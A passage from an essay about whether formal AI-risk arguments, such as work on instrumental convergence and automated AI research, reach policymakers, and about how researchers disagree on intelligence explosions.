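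Formal arguments may also have reached officials through other people. The safety researcher who used Turner's paper to explain instrumental convergence to her colleagues at DeepMind probably influenced what some of them later told others, but footnotes wouldn't record that. Some of the ideas have entered official texts. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, both the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the European Union's AI Act treat AI that develops better AI as a key concern. Finding out how that concern got there would take drafts, correspondence and interviews with the staff who wrote the texts. Academic citation counts, such as the 32 that one university's record lists for Cohen and colleagues, don't show whether any legislator read the article.

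Specialists can follow the mathematics and still disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The company staff may know more, since they see the newest systems at work, or they may be more inclined to believe in what their employers are building. To decide whom to believe, officials need to know which explanation is right, and they can find out only if the companies let outsiders see the evidence.
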